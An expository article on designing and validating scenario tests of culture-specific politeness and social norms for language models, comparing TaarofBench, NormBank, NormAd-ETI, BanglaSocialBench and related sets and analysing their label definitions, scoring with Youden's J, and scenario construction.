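# Building and validating scenario tests of culture-specific politeness and social norms for language models

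## What a scenario test of social norms measures

A scenario test of social norms gives a language model a short social scene and checks whether it replies as people in a particular community would expect. Researchers build such tests because a model can write fluent, courteous sentences in a language and still break social rules that its speakers have followed since childhood.

At the end of a taxi ride in Iran, the driver says, "Be my guest this time." A foreign visitor might thank the driver warmly and get out, but an Iranian passenger would recognise the offer as a ritual courtesy, refuse it and insist on paying. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) uses this scene to introduce TaarofBench, a set of 450 scenarios on Persian politeness. A scenario is a short description of a place, the roles of the people in it, some background and an opening remark, to which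 a model or a person must respond. The expected response is the kind of reply that the community anticipates or requires, such as the passenger's insistence on paying.

### Meaning beyond the words

Pragmatics is the branch of linguistics that studies what speakers mean beyond the literal meaning of their words. For example, "Can you pass the salt?" is literally a question about ability, but people understand it as a request. Similarly, the driver's sentence is literally an offer of a gift, but in an Iranian taxi it serves as a show of generosity, and the passenger is expected to show consideration in return.

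Iranians call the wider practice taarof. Gohari Sadr and colleagues describe it as a system of ritual politeness in which people often mean something other than what they say. A host repeats an offer after the guest has refused it, a guest turns down a gift while the giver presses it, and someone who receives a compliment plays it down while the other person reaffirms it. The ritual is also practical, because a driver's words alone may not reveal whether an offer of a free ride is sincere. If the passenger refuses at first, a driver who meant only to be gracious gets the fare, and one who really wants to give the ride away can keep insisting.

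A reply can be polite by most standards and still break a particular culture's norms. In one TaarofBench scenario, a colleague at an Iranian company offers to share lunch, and a model answers that it would love to try some and asks what there is. In another, a fellow student praises the model's handwriting, and the model thanks them and says how much it has been practising. Polite Guard, an Intel classifier that sorts text by politeness, rated both replies polite. But taarof, a form of Persian etiquette, called for refusing the lunch at first and responding modestly to the praise. The classifier rated about 84% of replies from Llama 3, a small model, at least somewhat polite, while only about 42% met the Persian expectation in scenes that called for taarof.

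A model that refused everything would not pass either. In another scene, an employee has brought a traditional drink from home and offers it to the chief executive after a meeting. Declining it would seem disrespectful. About 70% of TaarofBench consists of ritual-expected scenarios, in which the norm calls for a ritual move such as refusing at first. The rest are direct-expected scenarios, in which that move would be out of place and people want a plain response. A model therefore has to produce the ritual move and identify when it is expected.

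### What counts as a social norm

The rule that the passenger follows is a social norm. *The Psychology of Normative Cognition*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes norms as a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden for various members in different situations. *NormBank* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023), a large collection of norms gathered from American crowd workers, gives drinking coffee as an example of how norms depend on role and situation. A customer may drink it in a café, but a barista on duty there breaks a norm by doing so, as does a child in a classroom. Conditions can also combine to change the norm. A waiter may drink soda, and people may generally drink soda while working, but a waiter who is actively working may not. A scenario therefore has to specify the place and roles before anyone can say what the right reply is.

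The word "norm" also has two meanings. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, separated descriptive norms, which are what most people do, from injunctive norms, which are what most people approve or disapprove of. They studied littering, where the two easily conflict. A car park full of rubbish shows that people drop it there, but many of the same people may agree that they should not.

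According to the review of *Norms in the Wild* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a norm as a rule that people prefer to follow on condition that they hold certain expectations. Empirical expectations concern what others do and will do. Normative expectations concern what others think one ought to do. An Iranian passenger who insists on paying expects other passengers to insist too, and expects that the driver would think less of someone who did not. If the passenger lost either belief, they might no longer want to insist.

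The side of a norm that a test records depends on what its builders asked people. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) reports the Global Study of Everyday Norms, which surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about 15 behaviours in each of 10 situations, such as laughing at a funeral or eating in a library. Participants rated how appropriate a combination was on a six-point scale, and smaller groups rated how common it was on a separate scale. The appropriateness ratings reflect the injunctive side of the norm, and *Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States* makes the same point about such ratings in general.

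Other sets mix what people usually do with what people approve of. Ziems and colleagues wanted NormBank to describe observable social life without moral verdicts, but their "expected" label covers both what duty requires and what is merely very likely. In the customs behind TaarofBench, calling one's own gift small is "common", while insisting on paying the bill is "expected". If most young passengers in Tehran began to accept the driver's first offer, the usual reply would change but the approved reply might not, and nobody could say which was correct unless the labels had a stated meaning.

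### Is politeness the same everywhere?

The classifier's ratings touch on an older question, which is whether politeness has a common core across languages. Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson gave the best-known affirmative answer in *Politeness: Some Universals in Language Usage* (1987). They start from "face", the public self-image that everyone wants to keep up. Negative face is the wish to act without interference, and positive face is the wish for approval. Many ordinary acts threaten one or the other. A request presses on the hearer's freedom, and a criticism on the hearer's standing. Speakers, on this theory, gauge the size of the threat as a sum:

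*W* = *D* + *P* + *R*

*W* is the weight of the threat, *D* the social distance between speaker and hearer, *P* the hearer's power over the speaker, and *R* how much of an imposition their culture considers the act to be. As *W* grows, speakers move from plain speech to friendly or deferential wording, then to hints, and finally to silence. Brown and Levinson take the calculation to be universal, though cultures assign different values to *D*, *P* and *R*.

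Scholars of East Asian languages disputed this within a few years. Yoshiko Matsumoto (1988) argued that Japanese speakers attend more to their place in relation to others than to a private territory that others might invade. Sachiko Ide (1989) pointed out that Japanese speakers have to choose between honorific and plain forms even in remarks that threaten nobody, so the choice cannot be only a way of softening threats. Yueguo Gu (1990) argued that in Chinese, a host who presses an invitation on a guest does not normally threaten the guest's freedom, although the theory counts offers as threatening acts. Sofia Koutlaki (2002) similarly argued that offers and thanks in Persian taarof enhance people's face.

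In Brown and Levinson's scheme, the taxi driver's offer puts the passenger in the driver's debt, and the passenger's insistence overrides the driver's stated wish, so each is a threat that calls for softening. In Koutlaki's account, the offer and the insistence both honour the other person, and insisting less strongly would be a worse reply.

Defenders of the theory can answer that *D*, *P* and *R* leave room for such customs, and TaarofBench leaves that argument open. Gohari Sadr and colleagues interpret the gap between the classifier's ratings and the Persian expectations as a sign of the limits of Western politeness frameworks, but a program that grades wording is much cruder than a theory that accounts for distance, power and imposition. The gap does show that researchers cannot label Persian scenarios by running replies through a general politeness scale, so the labels have to come from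 knowledge of the custom.

### The discourse completion test

Linguists collected replies to imagined scenes long before anyone gave such scenes to a language model. In the early 1980s, Shoshana Blum-Kulka adapted the discourse completion test to study requests and similar acts. She, Juliane House and Gabriele Kasper then used it as the main instrument in a large comparison of requests and apologies, published as *Cross-Cultural Pragmatics* (1989). The participant reads a description of a scene and writes the missing line of dialogue. In one well-known item, a student has to start cooking for guests, but a flatmate has left the kitchen in a mess after a party, and the participant writes what the student says. Because everyone answers the same item, researchers can compare Hebrew requests with German or English ones, or change only the relationship between the speakers and see how the wording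 changes.

A TaarofBench scenario has much the same parts, with the model as the participant. *BanglaSocialBench* (Sijan, Rifat and colleagues, 2026), a test of social language in Bangladesh, draws on a related tradition. Its items on forms of address are built around the linguist Dell Hymes's list of what shapes speech, which includes the setting, the participants and the purpose. Hymes held that competence in a language means suiting one's words to the occasion as well as getting the grammar right. Bangla, for example, has three forms of "you": *apni* for elders, strangers and people in authority, *tumi* for peers and others on familiar terms, and *tui* for close friends, siblings and children. A sentence can be grammatical with any of them, but the wrong one can insult the listener.

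A known weakness of the method is that people may write what they would not say. Leslie Beebe and Martha Cummings (1996) compared refusals that English speakers gave on the telephone with refusals that others wrote on a questionnaire, and found more hedging, more repetition and more talk overall on the telephone. This problem especially affects taarof, which runs over several rounds of offering and refusing, because one written line captures only one round. Gohari Sadr and colleagues also gave scenarios to human participants, including one in which a host keeps pressing chocolate on a guest who is already full. A non-Iranian participant wrote, "Excuse me? I said no!", which few guests would say aloud to their host. When researchers compare people with a chatbot that only writes, this weakness affects only the people's answers, because the chatbot has no separate way of speaking that its written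 answers could misrepresent.

### Facts, values and situations

A quiz on cultural facts can also be called a test of social norms, but it measures something different from a scenario test. *Measuring Social Norms of Large Language Models* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) uses 12,383 multiple-choice questions from an American online learning platform for schoolchildren. In one question, the pupil must identify which of four rules is a law, and the answer is the rule about stopping at a red light. About four fifths of the questions are in language arts, with tasks such as telling a fact from an opinion. A model could do very well on these questions without knowing how to reply appropriately to a taxi driver in any country.

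The question "Is it okay to eat with your left hand in India?" names both the custom and the country, so a model can answer it from recall alone. *NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) uses it as an example of what to avoid. Its test set, NormAd-ETI, consists of short stories with no sign of where they take place. In one, Alice offers Mark a plate of food with her right hand at a dinner gathering, and the model has to judge whether that is acceptable. The researchers first give the model the relevant rule, only the name of a country, or the country together with an abstract value such as hygiene in dining. If a model is given the rule and still misjudges the story, ignorance of the custom cannot be the reason. Even the best models of 2024 misjudged more than 18% of the stories under that condition, whereas two graduate students who judged a sample of 480 were right about 96% of the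 time. Knowing a norm and applying it are evidently separable, at least in those models.

Surveys of values are even less like scenario tests. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (Branco, Silva and colleagues, 2026), a critical review of cultural tests, describes work in which researchers put 30 questions from the World Values Survey to models and compared the answers with those of human respondents, grouped by gender, education, class and age. A close match means that the model reproduces the spread of opinion in a population, but it doesn't show whether the model would press the driver to take the money.

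A society's values help predict its norms, but how they do so depends on the behaviour. Eriksson and colleagues found that societies that put care and liberty above loyalty, authority and purity are more permissive overall, especially about vulgar behaviour, but stricter about conduct that inconveniences others in a particular situation. A society's broad values are therefore of limited use for predicting a norm unless the behaviour and the place are also known. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) likewise supports testing models on many concrete situations, because the pattern of differences between societies can change from one behaviour to the next.

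Branco and colleagues object to TaarofBench because it covers a single, very particular kind of interaction, and they think a cultural test should be much broader. In their own guidelines, they ask for short factual questions with one right answer, such as the year of Portugal's republican revolution. The taxi scene cannot meet that standard, because an Iranian passenger can insist on paying in many ways. The objection is fair against anyone who treats a TaarofBench score as a measure of Iranian culture at large, but it has little force against the narrower claim that the set tests how a model handles taarof.

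### The sets compared

To answer the taxi driver well, a model has to recognise that taarof applies, identify what it requires and compose a suitable reply. Most other test sets require only part of this. *Can I introduce my boyfriend to my grandmother?* (Saffari, Shafiei and colleagues, 2024) presents the Iranian Social Norms dataset, which is modelled on NormBank. Each item gives a place, sometimes a description of the person, and a behaviour, and the model only has to choose a label. One item describes an unmarried Muslim woman obtaining her father's consent at a wedding ceremony. In the Bangladeshi items, the model chooses among forms or ready-made replies. The Global Study began as a survey of people, and researchers now have models estimate the average rating that a society gave. NormBank is mainly a store of labelled situations from which others can draw test items.

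| Set | Year | Community | Size | Label scheme | Form of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaarofBench | 2025 | Iran | 450 scenarios | A written expectation for each scenario, ritual-expected or direct-expected | Free reply in a role |
| NormBank | 2023 | Mainly the United States, through crowd workers there | About 155,000 norms | Expected, okay, unexpected | Label for a behaviour in a situation |
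| Iranian Social Norms | 2024 | Iran | 1,699 norms | Expected, normal, taboo | Choice of label |
| NormAd-ETI | 2024 | 75 countries | 2,633 stories | Yes, no, neutral | Judgement of acceptability |
| BanglaSocialBench | 2026 | Bangladesh | 1,719 items | One correct option, or for pronouns a primary and sometimes a secondary form | Choice among options |
| Global Study of Everyday Norms | 2025 | 90 societies | 150 scenarios, 25,422 participants | Average appropriateness on a six-point scale | Numerical rating |

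## What the expected and unexpected labels mean

TaarofBench, NormBank and the Iranian Social Norms set all use the word "expected". In TaarofBench, it describes a scenario in which the norm calls for a ritual move. In the other two, it describes a behaviour. A test that scores replies needs one label for the scenario and another for the response, and the two are easy to confuse.

### The scenario and the response

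In one TaarofBench scenario, a chief executive has bought an employee an end-of-year present, and the employee should decline at first by saying something like "You shouldn't have". In another, a branch manager is giving out souvenirs at a gala dinner, and the same refusal from an honoured guest might seem disrespectful.

| Reply | End-of-year present (ritual-expected) | Gala souvenir (direct-expected) |
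|---|---|---|
| Declines at first | Expected response | Unexpected response |
| Accepts at once | Unexpected response | Expected response |

The expected response to an insistent host is sometimes to accept. In the chocolate scene, the guest has already declined a couple of times and the host keeps insisting. The expected response is now to accept out of respect, even if the guest doesn't mean to eat the chocolate. A test builder who reduced taarof to "refuse what people offer" would mark that response as incorrect.

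Gohari Sadr and colleagues write each scenario as a set of six parts:

*I* = {*E*, *R*ᵤ, *R*ₘ, *C*, *U*, *A*ₑₓₚ}

*E* is the place, *R*ᵤ the user's role, *R*ₘ the model's role, *C* the background and *U* the user's opening remark. *A*ₑₓₚ is the expected pattern of response, written out in a sentence or two, and it determines whether a reply passes. The researchers use the scenario type, which is not one of these six elements, to sort their results.

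Some of these written expectations are more specific than others. When a boss gets up to pour coffee and offers the employee some, the employee should decline politely before accepting, and a reader can check whether a reply does this. The direct-expected examples in the paper only describe the wrong reply. For instance, when a cooking instructor asks a student to taste a cake, the expectation is that refusing might seem unhelpful and impolite. A student who says "Maybe in a minute" has neither refused nor accepted, and the expectation doesn't specify whether that is acceptable. Ruling out only one kind of reply lets many others pass, which probably makes these scenarios easier.

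Behaviour that is common but disapproved of is hard to label under any of these schemes. In another TaarofBench scene, two friends are buying popcorn at a cinema, and one says, "I got this one, you paid last time." The other should insist on paying. Llama 3 instead accepted and offered to get the drinks, which counted as a failure. Suppose that many young friends in Tehran now take turns like this, while their parents find it cold. The approved reply would still be labelled expected, and taking turns would be labelled unexpected however many people did it. This is defensible in a test of etiquette, but the scheme has no label for a reply that people merely tolerate, so a slightly casual answer fails in the same way as a real insult.

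### Duty, probability and acceptance

NormBank and the Iranian Social Norms set both have a middle label for behaviour that people allow but do not call for. Saffari and colleagues modelled the Iranian labels on those Ziems and colleagues wrote for NormBank, but the definitions differ.

| Position | NormBank | Iranian Social Norms |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Expected: "required by duty or anticipated with high probability" | Expected: "widely accepted and aligned with cultural norms in Iran" |
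| Middle | Okay: "permitted or anticipated with moderate probability" | Normal: "tolerated and permissible but not necessarily common or preferred" |
| Bottom | Unexpected: "forbidden, stigmatized, taboo, or otherwise anticipated with very low probability" | Taboo: "uncommon, atypical, and contradict prevalent cultural norms in Iran" |

Each NormBank definition uses the word "or" to join what people ought to do and what they probably will do. The annotator instructions did the same, describing expected behaviour as what a person would be "predicted or required" to do. They described okay behaviour as something a person might reasonably do without any obligation. Annotators also had to pass a quiz before starting work. Its correct answers included that a behaviour cannot be both expected and okay in the same circumstances, and that reading a book is not expected of an airline passenger.

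These rules conflict when a behaviour is very likely but optional. Nearly every passenger on a long flight may look at a screen, though nobody has to. Looking at a screen is therefore "expected" if judged by probability but "okay" if judged by obligation. The annotator may choose only one label, and the definitions don't determine which.

Filming a road accident, which appears among the Iranian norms, is harder to label. Suppose most bystanders film but most people think they should not. Under NormBank's definitions, filming would be both Expected, because it is likely, and Unexpected, because it carries a stigma. In the Iranian set, it would fit none of the three labels. It is too common to be Taboo, because that definition requires all its conditions to hold, and it is neither accepted nor permissible enough for the other two.

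This difficulty could arise with real items. For example, the Iranian annotators labelled a woman appearing in the street without any hijab as Taboo. Where that becomes common but many onlookers still condemn it, the label no longer fits its definition.

Mixing the two ideas is understandable, because "expected" can mean either required or likely, and much everyday behaviour is both. Customers in a shop, for example, have to pay, and nearly all of them do. The mixture causes problems only when what people usually do differs from what they approve of, but a test of a particular culture's etiquette is likely to include many such cases.

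### What a middle label costs

A middle label lets researchers separate what people require from what they merely allow, but it needs the clearest definition because it borders on both of the others. In one item from the Iranian set, a Muslim hands out votive food at a mosque, which is a religious custom. The annotators labelled this Normal, although it also seems to fit the definition of Expected, which covers what is widely accepted and in line with Iranian norms. They may have chosen Normal because nobody is obliged to give food away, but the definitions do not mention obligation.

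Saffari and colleagues gave the models even less guidance. They shortened the definitions in the prompt, so that Expected became "Widely accepted" and Taboo became "Uncommon, atypical", and they dropped the condition that taboo behaviour contradicts cultural norms. A model that applied these definitions literally would count a rare, harmless hobby as taboo but not a common, shameful act.

GPT-4o and five open models from 2024 did very badly on the middle label, Normal. Saffari and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of the share of items a model called Normal that really carried that label and the share of Normal items it found. F1 is high only when both shares are high, and zero when the model identifies no Normal items correctly. Across English and Farsi items, with and without a mention of Iran in the prompt, F1 on Normal ranged from 0 to 0.443. GPT-4o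 never exceeded 0.219 on Normal, though it scored between 0.715 and 0.810 on the other two labels. Aya-23, an open multilingual model, had the highest score on Normal but scored only 0.198 on Expected in the same run. Normal items make up 31% of the set, so this weakness lowers every overall score.

A low score on Normal may reflect an unclear label as much as a model's poor grasp of Iranian life. When Saffari and colleagues added "in Iran" to the English prompt, all six models improved on Taboo, and five improved on Expected while the sixth stayed level. On Normal, five of the six got worse. Naming the country apparently helped the models recognise what Iranians approve of and condemn, but not what falls in between, so ignorance of Iran does not explain the low Normal scores well. Saffari and colleagues attribute these scores to the ambiguity and flexibility of the middle category, and their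 own raters also agreed least on it.

Builders could drop the middle label, but they would then have to label every optional behaviour either "expected" or "taboo". A graded scale, such as the one in the Global Study of Everyday Norms, avoids these sharp boundaries, though builders still need to define what its numbers mean.

### When two responses are right

For each of the 590 questions in BanglaSocialBench about the Bangla forms of "you", annotators chose a primary form and could add a secondary one that was also acceptable. They added one for 157 questions, and a model passes those if it picks either form. This prevents the test from penalising a legitimate choice, but it also makes guessing more successful. A random choice among the three pronouns would pass 42% of the time, compared with 33% if every question had one answer.

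Sijan and colleagues also examined how models divided their probability among the options, which they could do for six of their twelve models. On questions with two acceptable pronouns, five of the six typically put nearly all the probability on one, just as they did when only one was acceptable. Sijan and colleagues interpret this as a failure to reflect the variation that people recognise. That may be too harsh, because the questions ask how a speaker would "conventionally" or "typically" address someone. A model can put nearly all its probability on the most typical form and still treat another as acceptable. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to ask separately whether each form is acceptable.

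The questions also differ in whether they are about what people usually say or what people consider appropriate. One is about the most commonly used expression when a passenger wants a lower rickshaw fare, and another is about the most appropriate reply when a teacher praises a student's answer. The usual and approved forms could differ in an item where a teenage boy tells an elderly cobbler to clean his shoes. The cobbler's age calls for the respectful *apni*, but many customers may say *tumi* because of his trade, and others may find that rude. Annotators could label one form primary and the other secondary, but the labels would not show which form people use and which they approve of.

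### When "Neutral" means that the norm does not apply

NormAd-ETI uses its third label differently. Rao and colleagues label a story Yes if the character's action follows a cultural norm, No if it violates one, and Neutral if it does neither. Each story comes with a rule. For Yes and No stories, the rule comes from the culture the story is about. For Neutral stories, it comes from a different group of countries on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which sorts societies by their answers to values surveys.

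In one Neutral story, Alex is having lunch at a friend's house and shares the meal with someone who arrives unexpectedly. The accompanying rule is that people may compliment food whatever they think of it. The story is Neutral only because this rule has nothing to do with sharing a meal, which most people would call kind.

Each label depends on whether the behaviour follows the rule, regardless of how common the behaviour is. In a British story, the rule is to plan ahead and arrive within the agreed time. Alice confirms a time but arrives ten minutes late, so the label is No, even if most British guests are sometimes ten minutes late.

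Even when given the rule, the best models that Rao and colleagues tested averaged 42% on Neutral stories, while two graduate students scored 98% on a sample. Rao and colleagues suspected that the models were overconfident and too ready to agree. Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026) offered another explanation in *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*. The prompt asks whether the action is socially acceptable and offers Yes, No and "Neither", but doesn't define "Neither", which could be read as meaning that the rule is irrelevant or that the action is a borderline case.

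Each answer therefore combines two decisions: applicability, which is whether the norm bears on the story, and conformity, which is whether the action follows the norm if it applies. Singh and colleagues tested how well models made each decision, using a corrected release of 2,615 stories from 75 countries (943 Yes, 875 No and 797 Neutral). They ran five small open models and two much stronger commercial ones, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

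As in the original study, each model received the rule, then the country with an abstract value, then the country alone. Under the original question, average accuracy fell from 78% to 61% to 55%. Most of the loss came from Neutral stories. The models identified 47% of these when given the rule, but only 5% when given the country alone.

For example, in one story Maria arrives early, greets her host warmly and thanks her before leaving. The accompanying rule is to dress neatly and avoid old clothes, so the correct label is Neutral. When only the country is given, the model gets the story, the word "Peru" and a question about whether Maria's conduct is acceptable, but not the rule. "Yes" is then a sensible answer, but it counts as an error. The country doesn't help either, because the researchers originally wrote the story for Austria, and Peru is incidental. This kind of mismatch affects every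 Neutral story in the corrected release.

### Measuring the two decisions separately

Singh and colleagues therefore wrote two separate questions. For applicability, the model had to decide whether the rule, or the country's norms, applied to the action, without judging whether the action was acceptable. For conformity, it had to answer Yes or No for the 1,818 stories where the norm applied.

They scored both questions with Youden's J, a measure that the statistician W. J. Youden proposed in 1950 for diagnostic tests:

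*J* = sensitivity + specificity − 1

Sensitivity and specificity are the success rates on the two classes. For applicability, the classes are stories to which the norm does not apply and stories to which it does. A perfect model has a *J* of 1. A model that labels every story applicable gets all the applicable stories right and all the Neutral stories wrong, so its *J* is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. Its accuracy would be almost 70%, the share of applicable stories in the set. Random guessing also gives a *J* of about 0, and a negative *J* means the model does worse than chance.

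| What the model sees | Accuracy on the original question | Neutral stories identified | Mean *J*, applicability | Mean *J*, conformity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule | 78% | 47% | 0.629 | 0.876 |
| Country and abstract value | 61% | 14% | 0.237 | 0.679 |
| Country only | 55% | 5% | 0.045 | 0.534 |

When models are given only the country, applicability falls almost to chance, while conformity stays well above it for most models. A single accuracy score can hide this difference. Gemini 3.8 Flash, given only the country, scored 65% on the original question, but it classified about 94% of the Yes and No stories correctly and none of the Neutral ones. Nearly all of its errors were on Neutral stories, whose label depended on a rule it was not given.

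The applicability question is hardly easier to answer than the original one at this level. A Peruvian could reasonably say that Peruvian norms apply to thanking a host, and that answer would be marked wrong. The figure of 0.045 is therefore weak evidence that models cannot tell when a norm applies. Singh and colleagues likewise claim only that the prompt does not give enough information to settle the answer. Nobody has tested people on the country-only version, and some of the models' difficulty with it may still come from not knowing the country's customs.

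The middle row suggests a more serious problem with the models. Rao and colleagues gave stories with a country and an abstract value to graduate students from India, China and South Korea, three for each country. By majority vote, the students got about 92% of the Neutral stories right. That is only 11 stories out of 12, but it suggests that an irrelevant value can give people enough information to recognize a Neutral story. If larger human studies agree, the models' low *J* of 0.237 would reflect a real weakness in judging relevance.

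*J* can also obscure which kind of error a model makes. Given only the country, Ministral-3B rejected 90% of the acceptable actions and almost never accepted a violation, so its conformity *J* was 0.098. Gemma-4B made the opposite error, accepting 51% of the violations, and its *J* was 0.430. A report that gives *J* should therefore also give both error rates.

### Attempts to repair the question

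The simplest fix is to tell the model what "Neither" means. Singh and colleagues added a clause explaining that it was the answer when the rule did not apply. When the models were shown the rule, the clause raised the share of Neutral stories they identified from 47% to 80%. But they also began answering "Neither" to stories where the rule did apply, and their accuracy on Yes and No stories fell from 92% to 79%. When the models were shown only the country, the clause raised the share of Neutral stories they identified to just 17%.

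Much of the gain evidently came from making the models more willing to choose the third answer, Neutral, rather than from the definition. As a control, the researchers added a clause that gave no definition and simply allowed Neutral when a situation was neither clearly Yes nor clearly No. When the models were also shown the rule, this clause raised the share of Neutral stories they identified to 66%.

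Defining all three options worked better. When given the rule, the models identified 73% of the Neutral stories and still got 93% of the Yes and No stories right. Their *J* for spotting irrelevant rules was 0.68, slightly higher than the 0.63 from the separate applicability question. One carefully defined question can therefore work well when the model is given the rule. When given only the country, the models identified just 8% of the Neutral stories with the same definitions.

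The most ambitious repair replaced the three options with four sentences, each combining relevant or irrelevant with acceptable or unacceptable. Given only the country, the models then identified 69% of the Neutral stories. But they also called the norm irrelevant in 59% of the stories where it applied, so the gain came mostly from calling norms irrelevant more often in general. *J* was only 0.69 + 0.41 − 1 = 0.10, which no version of the single question exceeded at the country level.

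If a model gives the single answer "Neither" to the story of Alice's lateness, researchers also can't tell whether it would have recognised lateness as a violation. If they ask about relevance and conformity separately, they can see that the model misjudged the rule's relevance and still find out whether it knows that lateness breaks the rule.

A model can confuse the decisions even when it is asked about them separately. A rule applies equally to a story that follows it and a story that breaks it, so a model should call the rule irrelevant equally often in both. The two commercial models came within one percentage point of this when they saw the rule. The five small models called the rule irrelevant more often when the character had broken it, by 38 points on average and by 60 in the worst case. They seem to have confused a rule that doesn't apply with a rule that the character broke. When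 the researchers had Gemma-4B write a short rationale before answering, its gap fell from 56 points to 15.

Singh and colleagues call this difference between stories that break the rule and stories that follow it the conflation gap, and they recommend publishing it with every applicability score. Their evidence comes from one test set and only two strong models, so it doesn't show how large a model must be to keep the decisions separate. The country-only label is a problem for any model, because a model can't judge whether a rule is relevant without seeing the rule.

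### What a definition has to state

A complete definition for the taxi scene would state that taarof applies and that the driver's first offer calls for a ritual refusal. It would then state that the passenger should insist on paying, in any wording that makes the insistence clear, and that accepting at once is out of place. It would also specify that the label records what Iranians approve of, whether or not most passengers still do it, and which Iranians are meant. If a plain "How much is it?" is tolerable but not ideal, the definition has to specify whether that passes.

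A third label needs the same care, because it could mean that people tolerate the behaviour, that they disagree about it or that the norm doesn't apply to the scene. Test builders who want to record more than one of these need a label for each. Singh and colleagues advise test builders to publish a separate label for whether the norm applies, and to score conformity only where it does.

Raters and models should also work from the same definitions. If a model chooses a label, its prompt should explain every option as fully as the raters' instructions did and include whatever the label depends on. If it replies in a role, as in TaarofBench, the definition would give away the answer, so the scenario has to contain the details that determine which reply is right.

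## Writing scenarios across topics, relationships and settings

Test builders have to establish a norm, such as that a passenger should insist on paying, before they can write a scenario about it. They have taken norms from published studies, the experience of native writers and drafts by language models, and the choice of source affects which scenarios end up in the test.

### Where the norms come from

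Gohari Sadr and colleagues began by listing 30 types of taarof described in 15 references, most of them academic articles and theses. One reference compares how Persians and Australians respond to compliments, and another is a doctoral thesis on writing an Iranian romance novel in English. Three references contribute to more than half of the list: an article by Sajjad Soleimanifar, a chapter by the anthropologist William Beeman and the Cultural Atlas, an Australian website about national customs. Some types are narrow, such as telling a person who returns a borrowed item to keep it longer, while others, such as exaggerated generosity, are broad enough to include many of the rest.

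With such a list, other researchers can trace a norm to its source. But some entries only describe what people often do, such as offering others their place in a queue, and these descriptions can become rules when they are turned into test scenarios. According to the list, a person who hears a compliment "may" refuse it and play themselves down, but in the scenarios the person "should" downplay it. A simple "thank you" would therefore fail the test, even though the list allows it.

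The references also document when taarof is expected, but the paper's direct-expected scenarios have no citations. One listed reference, from Azar Mirzaei's thesis on Persian requests, could help because it concerns speakers who reject the ritual in advance to invite a sincere answer. If the taxi driver said, "No taarof, the ride is free," the passenger would have some reason to take the offer literally. Iranians can also say this as a courtesy, so raters would still have to judge the scenario.

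Sijan and colleagues had six writers who had lived in Bangladesh all their lives brainstorm everyday situations. The writers could consult novels, plays and ethnographies for ideas but could not copy text, characters or plots, partly so that the items would not already be in models' training data. For the part of the test about social customs, the writers condensed what they knew into 14 topics, each with one or two "cultural scripts". The linguists Cliff Goddard and Anna Wierzbicka developed this format to state a community's assumptions in very simple words that translate easily. One script on hospitality is, roughly, that a guest who declines food is being polite, so the host should insist many times. In the matching item, a guest says, "No, no, I won't eat anything," and the option that fits the script is to press them to take a little.

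The scripts make it easy to see which assumption an item depends on, but they don't mention exceptions. A guest with diabetes may mean the refusal, and these items would not show that a model that always chose to insist had gone too far. Some wrong options are also too easy to reject. In an item about anger at a spouse in a market, they include shoving the spouse, shouting in the shop and announcing that one's anger is at eight out of ten. Someone who has never been to Bangladesh could rule these out. A better wrong option would be right in another country or with a different person.

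Saffari and colleagues had a language model write the first drafts. Two native speakers of Farsi supplied an example for each label and compared the output of three models on 100 samples. They chose Claude because the norms it wrote were more specific to Iran. They then asked it for norms that varied with the person or place, and for customs that might surprise foreigners. Three native speakers cut the 2,100 drafts to 1,500 and edited them. Later additions brought the total to 1,699. The researchers had also asked Claude to label the norms, to make it more decisive, but they discarded its labels and had people do the labeling.

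This method quickly covers many places, and the finished set includes 197 of them. But reviewers can remove a bad draft much more easily than they can notice a missing norm. A custom that Claude didn't know could enter the set only through the last 200 or so additions. The request for surprising customs also favours striking customs over ordinary ones, so the set is not a representative sample of Iranian daily life.

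### Filling in a scenario

Once the writers have a norm, they need a scenario to test it. Every TaarofBench scenario has the same six parts, shown below for one about a neighbour who needs eggs.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| *E*, the place | An apartment |
| *R*ᵤ, the user's role | A woman |
| *R*ₘ, the model's role | Her neighbour |
| *C*, the background | The neighbour has run out of eggs and has come to borrow some |
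| *U*, the opening remark | "Come in, don't just stand at the door." |
| *A*ₑₓₚ, the expected response | Decline the invitation at first |

A fixed template joins the first five parts into a prompt that asks the model to imagine the scene and take the next turn. The prompt doesn't include the expected response. The words "in Iran" are in the template, not in any of the six parts, so the researchers could delete the country from every scenario without changing anything else.

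The form doesn't record how well the two people know each other. "Neighbour" could mean someone who moved in last week or a friend of twenty years, and the friend might walk straight in without seeming rude. The form also has no field for the number of offers already made, so the writer has to put that in the background, as in the scene where the host keeps pressing chocolate on a guest. A writer can leave out such details on purpose, such as whether the woman really wants company, which the neighbour wouldn't know either. But if a missing detail would change the expected response, people and models will each fill it in for themselves, and their answers will differ for reasons unrelated to their knowledge of taarof.

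### Topics, settings and stages

Gohari Sadr and colleagues sorted their scenarios into 12 topics, including gifts, invitations, food and drink, payment, compliments and requests. They also sorted them by setting, with 23.3% formal, 21.3% social and 55.3% casual. They used these categories to check coverage and did not show them to the models.

People wrote only a third of the 450 scenarios, and GPT-4 produced the rest as variants of these originals, so the coverage is thinner than the total suggests. The paper gives the number of originals as 100 in one place and 150 in another. Only 150 fits the total, since each original has two variants. It also fits the shares for setting, which come to 35, 32 and 83 originals.

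Twelve topics, three settings and two kinds of scenario make 72 combinations, with about two originals each on average. The direct-expected scenarios have only about 45 originals for 36 combinations, so some combinations must have just one original or none. Separate totals for topics and settings don't show these gaps, so builders should publish a table with a count for each topic in each setting.

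The scenarios also differ in the stage of taarof they test. In 43.9% of cases, the model has to initiate the ritual. In one scene that seems to belong to this group, a friend agrees to lend the model's character money for a house, and the character should first ask whether the friend is really comfortable with it. In 25.5%, the model has to recognise a ritual remark and answer it suitably, for example by declining an invitation. In the remaining 30.6%, it has to reciprocate, as when both diners insist on paying.

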